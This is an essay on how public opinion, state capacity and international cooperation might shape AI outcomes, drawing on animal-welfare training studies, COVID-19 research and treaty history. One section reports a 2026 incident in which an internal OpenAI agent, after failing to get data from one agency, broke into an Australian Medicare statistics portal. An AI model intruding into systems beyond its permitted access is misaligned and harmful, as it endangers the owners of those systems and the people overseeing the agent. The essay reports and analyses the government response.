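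In *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) provide the best evidence that text can change a model's attitude to animals. They gave one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, extra training on artificial documents that showed concern for animals, and gave another copy documents about urban density. Both then had the usual training in following instructions. The first copy scored 55.7% on the Animal Harm Benchmark, which tests how well a model's answers avoid harm to animals, and the second scored 44.8%. The first also showed more compassion towards humans.

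Other results are less encouraging. *Assert, don't describe* reports that training a Llama model on 100 short passages in favour of animal welfare lowered its score, probably because the narrow set of texts displaced some of what the model had learned from a much broader set. It also cites research in which later training in helpfulness weakened a model's concern for animals. These findings don't contradict Brazilek and Tidmarsh, since the effect of their documents could have shrunk during later training and still left an 11-point gap. But all this work used text that researchers had written or picked to train a model, so it doesn't test whether a model changes when public opinion does.

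### One line in a constitution

Developers also write documents describing the values they want their models to have, and use AI to score a model's answers against these documents during training. Anthropic's document, which it calls a constitution, lists the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the things its model, Claude, should weigh. OpenAI's equivalent mentions animals in an example of an answer that moralises too much. A public norm would affect these documents mainly by changing the views of the few people who write them.

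In March, Kankyoku suggested that Anthropic's line had a large effect on how Claude treats animals. The company added the line between the 4.5 and 4.6 generations of Claude, and the newer models scored significantly higher on the animal-harm benchmark. After more research, he added a correction to his essay saying he no longer believed the line explained why Claude did better than other companies' models. He thought the more likely reason was that Anthropic trains Claude to have values of its own, while most rivals train their models to act as obedient tools.

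Kankyoku could discover this mistake because he had linked a particular cause to a particular score. His advice about leaving a record for future AI isn't linked to any score, and it is hard to think of a result that would make him withdraw it. The correction also affects what advocates should ask for. If the general approach matters more than the one line, they should try to persuade other developers to adopt that approach, which Anima International now lists among its aims, rather than ask every developer to add the line.

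The new explanation is also a guess. It accounts for the gap between Claude and its rivals, but the original claim was about a jump between generations of Claude. To find the cause of that jump, Anthropic would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the line and one without. Dickens is sceptical for a different reason. In *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings*, he strongly doubts that the content of any such document could keep a superintelligent AI aligned.

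If a single line did work, other groups would want one too. According to Kankyoku, Beth Barnes of METR warned that every interest group might start pressing AI companies to train models on its preferred beliefs. Animals would probably lose that contest, because their advocates have less power than groups with more selfish aims. Barnes helped persuade Kankyoku for a time that training models on animal welfare might be a mistake.

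His own team's tests mostly brought him back to his earlier view. Most of the models' answers described animal welfare as important when the question was direct, but the models differed widely in whether their answers held to that position when a user pushed back or animal welfare conflicted with another consideration. These results are a good reason to think general principles aren't enough, but they don't answer Barnes's point about lobbying. Restraint by animal advocates would help only if meat companies and other lobbies also held back.

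The same objection has less force in lawmaking, where lobbying is already normal. In 2025 Anima International led a successful campaign to include animal welfare in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, though EU bodies still have to decide what the commitment requires of developers. Lawmaking is also the clearest route from public opinion to AI, because voters choose legislators, who can set rules for every developer at once. A legal duty to consider animals could survive a change in training methods that made constitutions obsolete, but only while governments could still enforce it.

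## State capacity and institutional competence

Legal duties on AI developers, bans on dangerous models, and orders to switch them off work only as well as the government enforces them. Better government might therefore help with nearly any problem that AI causes. The adviser's case for training health officials is a small part of this argument.

### What the term covers

State capacity is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of power that people often confuse. Despotic power is what rulers can do without negotiating with anybody. Infrastructural power, which is what "state capacity" usually means, is the ability to reach into society and put decisions into effect across the whole country. A medieval king might execute a rival on a whim, but he couldn't have collected an income tax. A modern democracy needs a trial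 to jail a thief, but it taxes nearly every wage packet.

In his 2013 essay *What Is Governance?*, the political scientist Francis Fukuyama similarly defined governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not it is democratic. He also thought that officials need enough independence from politicians to use their judgement, but not so much that they can ignore the public. The World Bank's broader definition also covers how people choose, monitor and replace their governments, as *National governance and excess mortality due to COVID-19 in 213 countries* explains.

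Jonathan Hanson and Rachel Sigman built an index of state capacity from measures of a state's ability to raise revenue, keep order by force, and administer policy. They found the three abilities so closely related that a single score could represent them all. This should worry anyone who hopes to strengthen a state's other abilities without also strengthening its ability to use force.

State capacity is distinct from a government's size, its aims and its expertise in AI. A government can spend half of the national income and still fail to get medicines to its clinics. An efficient secret police force has plenty of capacity, even though its aims are bad. A superb tax office may employ nobody who can tell whether a model is dangerous, and an institute full of AI researchers may have no power to make a company delay a release.

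### The Medicare breach, step by step

In an AI emergency, a government has to notice that something is wrong, understand it, decide what to do, act, and correct its mistakes. Australia went through all five steps in 2026 over a fairly small incident.

An internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, after failing to get non-public data from another agency. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and texts.

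| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident internally by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |
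| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |

The government knew about the breach for less than 14 of those 97 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI took "way too long" to report it, according to *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026). More competent officials could have shortened the first 83 days only by detecting the intruder themselves. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that an investigation will examine why government systems didn't detect the intruder.

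Noticing the problem took ordinary competence, such as checking server logs and reading incoming mail. OpenAI wrote to an address for tips from the public, and its email sat there for almost 36 hours. Understanding the flaw also required little knowledge of AI, because it was in an old website. Services Australia's own security team confirmed it with help from penetration testers, who attack systems to find their weak points. General competence would help far less in determining whether a model was deceiving its testers.

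The decision depended on the right people hearing the news, but it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office, Australia's AI Safety Institute and the National Cyber Security Coordinator. The pandemic charity's exercises could teach people whom to call. The responsible minister then acted on the cause by asking for the portal's data to be moved to a better-protected site, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. To correct its mistakes, the government set up a taskforce to review whether its procedures suit cyber incidents that involve AI.

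Australia might not take nine days to act in a real emergency. OpenAI reported no sign in its email that the model had reached patient records, so the staff had little reason to rush, and the deputy prime minister later called the impact relatively minor. But OpenAI did say that one of its models had found a way to make a government server carry out the model's instructions. A country with an AI Safety Institute might have forwarded the email to the institute the same day.

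A government's competence also can't replace power over the developer. Albanese could express "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, but the agent belonged to an American company, and Australia found out about it when the company chose to write.

### What COVID-19 tested

Nearly every government faced COVID-19 at about the same time. A few months earlier, the Global Health Security Index had scored 195 countries on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, so researchers could compare the scores with what happened.

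Early results counted against the index. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) found that countries with higher scores tended to have more deaths per million people up to July 2020, with a correlation of 0.31. But well-organised countries also count their dead more carefully, and they tend to have older populations, whom the virus was more likely to kill. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* argues that most of the deaths missing from official counts were probably caused directly by the virus.

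Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct both problems for 183 countries. They estimated each country's excess deaths, meaning deaths above the normal number, in 2020 and 2021, and divided them by the number of COVID-19 deaths the country would have had if people of each age had died at American rates. A country with 2,000 excess deaths and an expected 1,000 has a ratio of 2. The correlation between the index and excess deaths was 0.11 before the correction for age and −0.39 after it, so once age was accounted for, countries rated as better prepared tended to do better.

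The parts of the index varied a great deal in how well they tracked this death ratio:

| What the index scores | Correlation with the death ratio |
|---|---|
| Government effectiveness | −0.60 |
| The whole index | −0.39 |
| Public confidence in government | −0.37 |
| Emergency planning | −0.27 |
| Exercising response plans | −0.12 |
| Emergency response operations | −0.03 |

These figures strengthen the case for improving government in general and weaken the case for the pandemic charity. Differences in government effectiveness account for about 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in the death ratio, while differences in exercising response plans account for about 1.5%, too little to distinguish from chance. The index relies on public documents, so it may not distinguish demanding exercises from token ones. Still, the adviser recommended the charity largely for its exercises, and this is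 the closest thing to a worldwide test of such exercises.

The correlations in the table don't adjust for wealth, and rich countries tend to have both effective governments and good hospitals. When Ledesma and colleagues compared countries while adjusting for income per person, 5 extra points on the whole index went with a death ratio 0.21 lower (range 0.08 to 0.35), against a world average of 1.79. But the result didn't hold when they used estimates of excess deaths from the World Health Organization or *The Economist*, which rely more on official counts. Some of the authors also had a stake in the result because, according to the GHS Index website, they worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index.

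A larger team had reached a much less favorable conclusion a year earlier in *The Lancet*. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) studied 177 countries up to September 2021, looking separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of those infected died. They first adjusted for income and for things governments mostly can't change, such as age and altitude. Then they tested 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society, one at a time.

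The Global Health Security Index, government effectiveness and state fragility did not predict how many infections a country had or the death rate among the infected. Countries with less corruption and more trust had fewer infections, but their death rate among the infected was no lower. The team calculated that, if the link with trust were causal, raising every country to at least Denmark's level of trust in government would have prevented 12.9% of the world's infections (range 5.7% to 17.8%). Doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented 40.3% (24.3% to 51.4%).

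Bollyky and colleagues warn that their study can't show what caused what. Trust between people is lowest in unequal and corrupt countries, so the 40.3% may partly reflect inequality or corruption. Their infection counts are model estimates, and their adjustments for seasons, altitude, income and other background factors left about 61% of the variation in infections unexplained. Their measure of government effectiveness also records how good people think public services are.

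The two studies partly disagree because they measure different things. A government that fails to stop infections but vaccinates its old people quickly can still prevent many deaths. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest another reason in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, which followed 59 countries from 2020 to 2024. In the first two years, higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths. But the link weakened when the researchers compared advanced and emerging economies only within their own groups, and in most years it was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that the index mostly picks up how developed a country's institutions are. Their sample leans towards richer countries, because poorer ones often lack monthly death records, and splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real link harder to detect.

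The evidence better supports the modest claim that capable governments are better informed. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* found that more effective governments had more complete records of infections and deaths. Trust in health workers also mattered, but not trust in government. Presumably, people who trust health workers are more willing to be tested.

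How much of this applies to AI depends on who has to cooperate. To slow a virus, a government needs millions of people to stay at home and get vaccinated, so it makes sense that trust between strangers matters. To stop a company from releasing a dangerous model, it may need only a few hundred people to cooperate. Trust could then matter much less, and legal authority and technical skill much more. Trust would matter again if an AI attack took down payment systems and the government had to ask everyone not to panic.

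None of this research shows that a donor can raise state capacity. The evidence for having a competent government is much stronger than the evidence for any particular million-dollar grant to produce one. Countries that move from the bottom quarter to the top quarter for government effectiveness usually do so over decades and for many reasons.

### From vaccines to AI in Britain

Britain has the clearest claimed case of pandemic experience carrying over to AI. Its Vaccine Taskforce, a small unit with outside experts, bought the country's COVID-19 vaccines early and is widely seen as a success. In April 2023, the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* announced a Foundation Model Taskforce, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce, to work on large general-purpose AI systems. That June, the government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*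 promised the new body the Vaccine Taskforce's "agility and delegated authority". As chair, Hogarth would report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary.

The government copied a way of organising a unit, with a chair from outside the civil service, a short reporting line to the top and permission to decide quickly. Neither announcement mentions people or procedures moving from the earlier unit to the new one. Hogarth was a technology investor who had co-written a yearly report on AI. If the adviser's theory were that officials who practise on one emergency will handle the next, this case would offer little support for it. The case fits better with one of the charity's other possible paths, in which a ministry works out a good procedure and other ministries copy it.

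The government soon turned the unit towards "Frontier AI", the most advanced models, and the dangers they could pose. It had already done so when the University of Birmingham reported that one of its academics had joined. The unit became the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 and the AI Security Institute in 2025. That August, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became the prime minister's AI adviser (10 Downing Street, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser*, 2025). In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos and showed that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) quotes the technology secretary saying that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work.

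Britain therefore has a body that can notice and understand a danger, and Leung's appointment gave it direct access to the person who decides. It is much less clear how much credit the Vaccine Taskforce deserves. Ministers like to compare a new project to an old success, and the government might well have funded an AI unit anyway. Saving six months of argument about how to set one up could be valuable if AI timelines are short, but the announcements don't show that the Taskforce's example did this.

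The borrowed design also isn't specific to safety. In April 2023 the taskforce's main stated purpose was to spread AI through the economy and build "sovereign" British capability, with safety as a means of winning trust. In July 2026 the government cited the same example again. Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* quotes the Cabinet Office on learning from the Vaccine Taskforce, this time to improve public services and raise growth. Vallance was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic, which gives the new taskforce a personal link to the vaccine effort that the 2023 one lacked.

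As part of the same changes, responsibility for the AI Security Institute is moving to the prime minister's office, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. The department that ran it no longer exists. Being closer to the prime minister may give the institute more influence. But it will also sit beside a taskforce whose job includes getting the public sector to adopt AI, and a finding that a popular model is unsafe would be inconvenient for that taskforce.

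### Reforming government or preparing for AI

A donor who believes that government matters for the AI transition still has to choose between funding work to make government more competent in general and work to prepare it for AI in particular.

Forethought's *The AI Adoption Gap* argues that the US federal government is falling behind companies in using AI, and that this will leave it unable to respond to dangers or oversee those with more advanced tools. A regulator whose staff read every document themselves can't keep up with a company whose models write thousands of pages a day. A government that waits may also adopt AI in a panic during a crisis, when nobody has time to check it. But rushing to adopt AI now is also risky, because somebody could tamper with the systems or officials could use unsafe ones.

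Much of Forethought's advice is ordinary reform, such as faster software purchasing, better data systems and more technical staff, which would also help a government pay pensions. AI tools don't remove the need for such reform. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) describes a tax department that received a model for detecting fraud. The model identified fake firms, and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist, but the department still acted slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process for following up.

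*Radical Optionality*, by Winter and Charlie Bullock, makes the strongest argument for starting early. They think governments don't yet know enough to regulate transformative AI well, but that institutions take so long to build that waiting for certainty may leave too little time. They therefore recommend preparing to regulate without yet imposing heavy rules. Governments would protect employees who disclose dangers, test models before release, write legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and require companies to report on their most advanced models. Winter and Bullock expect the burden on companies to be negligible and the main cost to fall on taxpayers.

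The plan would have helped Australia, because a duty to report could have shortened the 83 days before OpenAI's email, which no improvement to the inbox could have done. But Winter and Bullock go too far in claiming that nearly anything that slightly improves the odds of a good transition is worth doing. Governments have limited staff and attention, so a useless reporting rule can take both from a useful one. Their reasoning would also justify almost any reform, a problem it shares with the many levers argument.

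Timing is a reason to prefer preparation aimed at AI over general reform. Suppose a testing unit takes two years to set up, while civil service reform takes ten years to show results. If there is an 80% chance that the important choices about AI come after the first two years, and a 30% chance that they come after the first ten, the reform has to be about 2.7 times as useful as the unit, once ready, to have the same expected value. It might be, because the unit could prepare for the wrong danger, while competent officials can respond to whatever happens. The reform would also improve schools and hospitals in the meantime, which is a good reason to fund it, but those benefits don't make it AI work.

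Reformers who claim that their work matters mainly for AI should focus less on how quickly a city issues building permits and more on cyber security, emergency powers, and how agencies buy software. They should also look for simple fixes. For example, Australia could have saved more than a day if someone had read one inbox on a Thursday.

Forethought also suggests planning for the possibility that the US government becomes too weak to do its job. Donors could support private or foreign substitutes for some of its functions, or keep a team of AI experts ready to join the government in a crisis. Such a team might be cost-effective on short timelines, since it needs only a handful of people and doesn't depend on improvements in the rest of the civil service.

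### What else a strong state can do

Everything so far depends on a government using its extra capacity well. The main objection to funding state capacity as preparation for AI is that a state which is better at noticing, deciding and acting is also better at watching its citizens, silencing opponents and racing other countries for advanced AI, so funders may be strengthening the most dangerous user of AI.

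COVID-19 research shows how easily a measure of state capacity can overlook the harm done by government controls. Bollyky and colleagues estimate that by the end of September 2021, China had had about 1 infection per 1,000 people, compared with 433 per 1,000 worldwide. China achieved this partly by confining people to their homes and tracking their movements. A study that counts only infections records this as the best result in the world and leaves out the harm those controls did. An index of AI preparedness could easily repeat the mistake by giving a high score to a government that can shut down any computer in the country within an hour.

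Bullock and colleagues explain the danger with an idea from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. Free societies live in a "narrow corridor", where the state is strong enough to keep order and society is strong enough to restrain the state. A state that gets too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one that gets too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" and leaves people at the mercy of whoever is powerful locally. Bullock and colleagues argue that AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction.

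AI could change how government works in three ways. It could take over decisions that officials now make case by case, such as whether to grant a benefit or open an investigation. Whole agencies could reorganise around automated systems. And AI could change how voters learn what the government is doing and make it respond. The first change matters most for abuse of power. Officials' discretion often makes government slow and inconsistent, but it also lets them refuse orders. A ruler who wants to arrest every critic currently needs thousands of police officers, clerks and judges, and some of them will refuse, leak the plan or stall. If AI does their work, the ruler no longer needs their cooperation.

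Racing is a separate problem, because even a government that respects its citizens could race. A state that can quickly hire experts, buy computers and build power stations is well placed to start a crash programme. Forethought lists faster arms races among the risks of government adoption, and Britain wanted its first AI taskforce to make the country "globally competitive".

The strength of the objection depends on how likely abuse is and how bad it would be. Suppose a grant that strengthens a government does 10 units of good if the government stays accountable and 30 units of harm if it doesn't. The grant breaks even when the chance of abuse is 25%. The chance may be well below that in a stable democracy, but a donor choosing among countries, or looking twenty years ahead, can't assume so. If AI makes tyranny permanent, the harm could be 1,000 units, and the chance of abuse would have to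 stay below 1% for the grant to do more good than harm.

A weak state can lose its authority to a company or group that controls AGI, so refusing to strengthen governments doesn't avoid the danger. Most citizens have no say over who runs an AI company, though they can vote out a government. A government can't check an AI company's power if it can't inspect the company's models or understand what it finds.

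Reforms can also add restraints on government while building its capacity. Bullock and colleagues propose keeping people in charge of important decisions, using technology that protects privacy, and finding new ways for citizens to take part. Several of Winter and Bullock's measures do the same. Protecting employees who report dangers gives the government information, and similar protection inside the government would help expose officials who misuse AI. In the example above, suppose strong checks reduce the chance of abuse from 25% to 10% but slow the government down, so that it does 8 units of good instead of 10. The grant is then worth 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 30 = 4.2 units instead of zero.

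The COVID-19 research offers some support for the idea that a government can both restrain its officials and perform well. Less corrupt countries had fewer infections and, where they had good access to vaccines, vaccinated more people. Controlling corruption restrains officials, and it may also help a government get things done. These are correlations, though, and corruption is only one kind of abuse, since an honest and efficient police force can still enforce an unjust law.

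This reply is weakest on timing. An agency can buy a surveillance system in months, but a court may take years to decide what the agency can do with it, and an emergency gives ministers an excuse to go ahead in the meantime. If AI timelines are short, a donor who funds both state capacity and checks on it may get the capacity first. It would be safer to start with measures that restrain the state while informing it, or that at least give it little new power over individuals, such as testing AI models and requiring companies to report incidents. A database that combines every citizen's health, tax and travel records would be a poor place to start because it gives the state much more of that power, even though it might be useful in a crisis.

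A check on government can improve its competence. In Australia, the emails about the Medicare breach became public because Senator Fatima Payman asked for them and the minister responsible released them to parliament. People who want the government to respond faster to the next incident can now see where this response stalled.

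## International cooperation in other domains

Even competent officials have little power over AI developers in other countries, as the Medicare breach showed, so governments worried about those developers need agreements with other governments. The most important would be between the United States and China. Some people therefore value work on global health, climate change and nuclear weapons partly as practice for an AI agreement, since rivals who have fought a disease together may find it easier to agree on limits for AI. The pandemic charity's officials might make foreign contacts that could help in the same way on a smaller scale.

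### How cooperation could carry over

People often call all of this spillover, but it could happen in at least five ways.

One way cooperation in other domains could help with AI is that governments learn to trust each other. The political scientist Andrew Kydd, in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005), treats trust as a belief about what the other side wants. A trustworthy government would rather both sides kept an agreement than cheat while the other side kept it. Untrustworthy governments also claim to be trustworthy, so the only useful evidence is actions that an untrustworthy government would probably avoid, which Kydd calls "costly signals". His main example is the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev gave up a class of missiles, withdrew from Afghanistan and let the governments of Eastern Europe fall.

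Suppose an AI agreement gains us 10 units of value if the other government keeps it and loses us 15 if it cheats. We should sign if the chance that the government is trustworthy is above 60%, but we currently put it at 40%. The government then joins a vaccination programme. A trustworthy government would do this 95% of the time and an untrustworthy one 90% of the time, because vaccines are cheap and popular, so our estimate rises only to 41%. If it let our inspectors into its data centres instead, which a trustworthy government would do 60% of the time and an untrustworthy one 10%, our estimate would rise to 80%. The cooperation that donors can most easily fund is usually closer to the vaccination programme, which barely changes our estimate.

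A government without good aims may still keep its promises to protect its reputation, if breaking one would make other countries refuse to deal with it. On this view, every treaty it keeps makes its commitment to an AI agreement more believable.

Ernst Haas used "spillover" in a narrower sense in *The Uniting of Europe* (1958), a study of the organisation through which six countries had pooled their coal and steel industries. His theory predicted that cooperation would spread to a new subject when existing cooperation couldn't succeed without it. A common market in steel, for example, works badly if transport charges and taxes still differ at every border, so officials and companies had reasons to press for more integration. In 1957 the same six countries agreed to found the European Economic Community. Haas later became much less confident in the theory.

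Negotiators can also reuse legal wording and technical methods, such as inspection procedures, even if they don't trust each other. People who meet through one problem may help with another. The best-known example is Pugwash, a series of conferences that has brought scientists from rival countries together since 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons.

| Mechanism | What we should see if it leads to AI agreements |
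|---|---|
| Trust from costly signals | AI agreements follow risky concessions, and cheap cooperation makes little difference |
| Reputation | Countries that keep their treaties find AI partners more easily, whatever the treaties were about |
| Spillover between institutions | Existing bodies take up AI because their own work requires it |
| Templates | AI agreements copy earlier clauses, even between rivals |
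| Personal networks | People from the earlier work take part in AI talks or advise those who do |

### Why a good record may not carry over

George Downs and Michael Jones give the best reason to doubt that reputations carry over from one field to another. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), they argue that a government has several reputations because its reasons for breaking promises vary by field. A government that misses its environmental targets because of a powerful coal industry may still pay its debts on time, and lenders know this. When a government breaks a promise, other countries mostly lose trust in its agreements that face similar pressures and matter no more to it than the one it broke.

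If Downs and Jones are right, American negotiators can learn almost nothing from China's record on vaccines about whether China would keep to a limit on training AI models. They would learn more from its record on arms control or the chip trade, because those agreements also involve military advantage and large commercial gains.

But some causes of broken promises affect every field. In January 2025 the United States announced it would leave the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. Neither withdrawal concerned AI, but they gave other governments reason to wonder whether an American AI agreement would outlast a change of president. So a reputation for breaking agreements may carry over to other fields more easily than a reputation for keeping them.

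Governments can also deliberately negotiate two issues together, which political scientists call issue linkage. Suppose an AI agreement is worth 6 units to one country and −2 to another, while a tariff deal is worth −1 to the first and 5 to the second. Each country would refuse one of the deals, but the package is worth 5 units to the first and 3 to the second, so both should accept it. This kind of bargaining doesn't require trust built in one area to carry over to the other.

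But when countries link issues, talks on all of them can fail together. Suppose talks on trade, climate, military matters and AI each have a 10% chance of breaking down in a given year. If the talks are separate, the AI talks have a 90% chance of lasting the year. If a breakdown in any of them stops all four, that chance falls to 66%.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and China responded by suspending talks with the United States on climate change and drug control and cancelling several military meetings. In July 2024 China suspended talks on nuclear arms control because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. A donor who had funded climate talks in the hope of helping with AI would have lost the talks and any goodwill they had created because of a dispute over Taiwan.

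### Smallpox and the Cold War

The Soviet Union proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide in 1958, while it and the United States were testing ever larger nuclear weapons. An American, D. A. Henderson, led the intensified campaign that the WHO began in 1967, and the Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

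The smallpox eradication campaign is weak evidence that health work can bring rivals together, though it is the favourite example of people who think so. The Soviet Union had walked out of the WHO in 1949 and came back only after Stalin's death, when a general improvement in relations with the West made cooperation possible. Later events don't suggest that the campaign added much trust either. The United States and the Soviet Union signed major arms agreements in 1972, in the middle of the campaign, but by the time the WHO declared smallpox eradicated, Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and the US Senate had shelved the next arms treaty.

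The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of that programme who left for the United States in 1992, said that it had kept tons of smallpox virus for use in war. If he is right, the government that donated smallpox vaccine was also preparing to exploit a world that had stopped vaccinating. American officials who judged its intentions about biological weapons by its vaccine donations would have been badly wrong. A government with good or bad intentions could easily have donated vaccine, as in Kydd's reasoning, and the Soviet record on vaccination was separate from its record on biological weapons, as Downs and Jones would expect.

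Personal networks did better. The American cardiologist Bernard Lown and his Soviet colleague Yevgeny Chazov got to know each other through research on sudden cardiac death. In 1980 they helped found International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize five years later. This is the closest historical match for the adviser's hope about the charity's officials, because a working friendship in medicine led to work on a different danger. It is much harder to say what the group changed. It also helped that Chazov was one of Leonid Brezhnev's doctors, which gave him access to the Soviet leadership that few health officials have.

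### From the ozone layer to the climate

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to cut production of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, and countries have phased out nearly all of these chemicals. If success in one field built trust or reputation for the next, the effect should have been easiest to see in climate change, because the two problems involved many of the same countries, scientists and diplomats, and the climate talks began within a few years.

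Climate negotiators copied the design of the ozone agreements, which began with a general convention in 1985 and added binding cuts in the Montreal Protocol of 1987, with easier terms for poor countries. They agreed on a general convention in 1992 and added binding cuts in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, again with easier terms for poor countries, but the results were very different. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy, and the United States never ratified Kyoto. Canada ratified it but announced its withdrawal in 2011, while staying in the Montreal Protocol.

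Canada behaved as a government would if its reputation on ozone were separate from its reputation on climate. Keeping its ozone promises cost little because only a few companies made the chemicals and they had found substitutes, whereas keeping its climate promises would have affected the whole economy. The ozone treaty's template was easy to reuse for climate, but the template was not why the ozone treaty had succeeded.

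Alarm also contributed to the ozone agreement. Scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after countries had signed a first, weak convention, and binding cuts followed within about two years. Global warming is slower and less visible, and it did not have the same effect on climate talks.

The protocol did eventually help with the climate. In 2016 its members agreed in Kigali to cut hydrofluorocarbons, powerful greenhouse gases that companies had adopted as substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals. The US Senate approved the change in 2022, although it had never approved Kyoto. This is quite close to what Haas described, since the members' solution had created a new problem that they were well placed to deal with. It suggests that institutions can extend their work to closely related problems, in this case ones involving the same companies and the same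 kinds of chemical, but AI models would be a much less closely related problem.

### The Baruch Plan and what came after

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan to the United Nations under which an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear activity. The United States would eventually give up its bombs, and no country could use a veto to escape punishment for cheating. The Soviet Union proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and arrange controls later. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

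The United States and the Soviet Union had more cooperation to build on than most rivals. They had just won a war together, in which the United States sent the Soviet Union billions of dollars of supplies, and had helped found the United Nations the year before. The trust didn't last, because the cooperation had depended on a shared enemy. The American offer was also a weak signal in Kydd's sense. The United States would keep its bombs until the controls were working, and it exploded two at Bikini Atoll in July, during the talks. To Soviet leaders, the plan could have come from a sincere government or from one that wanted to keep its monopoly.

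Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe studied the episode for lessons about other powerful technologies in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). They found that a frightening technology can win broad support for radical schemes of international control, but that this support can be shallow and cynical. Secrecy probably made agreement harder. Technical experts mattered, but they needed political skill, and policymakers mostly improvised instead of following a strategy. So alarm can lead people to consider a proposal that nobody would have considered a few years earlier, but rivals may still reject it.

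The United States and the Soviet Union did cooperate successfully on nuclear weapons after a crisis. In October 1962 they nearly went to war over missiles in Cuba. The following June they agreed to set up a direct communications link, and in August they signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. If anything, the crisis had lowered trust, because the Soviet government had lied about the missiles, but both leaders had seen how easily they could blunder into a war.

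Pugwash contributed to those talks. At a conference in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed automatic instruments that could detect underground tests with fewer inspectors, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy that December. But the two governments couldn't agree on how many inspections to allow in addition to the instruments, so the treaty left out underground tests. The network got a technical idea to both leaders within three months, which is impressive, but the leaders still settled for a ban they could verify from a distance.

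### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

COVID-19 alarmed nearly every government at once. In December 2021, WHO members decided to negotiate an agreement on preventing and handling the next pandemic. They adopted one about three and a half years later, in May 2025, and managed that partly by leaving the hardest question to a later annex.

Under the annex, countries that detect a dangerous germ would quickly share samples and genetic data. In return, drug companies that used them would set aside a share of their vaccines and medicines for the WHO to distribute. The main text would have participating companies provide 20% of what they produce during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation. Poor countries wanted firm guarantees because rich ones had bought up the early COVID-19 vaccines, while countries with large drug industries worried about the terms for companies. Governments could not sign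 the agreement until they had adopted the annex, and the agreement then needed 60 ratifications to take effect.

Here earlier cooperation had done harm. Poor countries' bad experience with vaccines affected the next agreement about vaccines, as Downs and Jones would predict. The negotiations are also a warning about relying on alarm. A pandemic that killed millions of people led governments to negotiate, but it didn't settle how they would divide the costs.

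The agreement offers little help with an American–Chinese deal on AI, whatever happens to the annex, because the two governments can't learn to trust each other through an agreement that one of them has left. China supported it, while the United States had already announced that it was leaving the WHO and took no part in the final negotiations.

### Washington and Beijing

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had suspended nuclear arms control talks four months earlier, so successful nuclear cooperation can't explain the statement. It also committed each government to little, since neither was known to want software in charge of its missiles and neither accepted inspections. By Kydd's reasoning, an untrustworthy government would have agreed as readily as a trustworthy one.

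The idea came back in a broader form two years later, when President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that this resembles Biden's agreement, but that China's account was more cautious, mentioning human control of AI but no particular limits on military systems.

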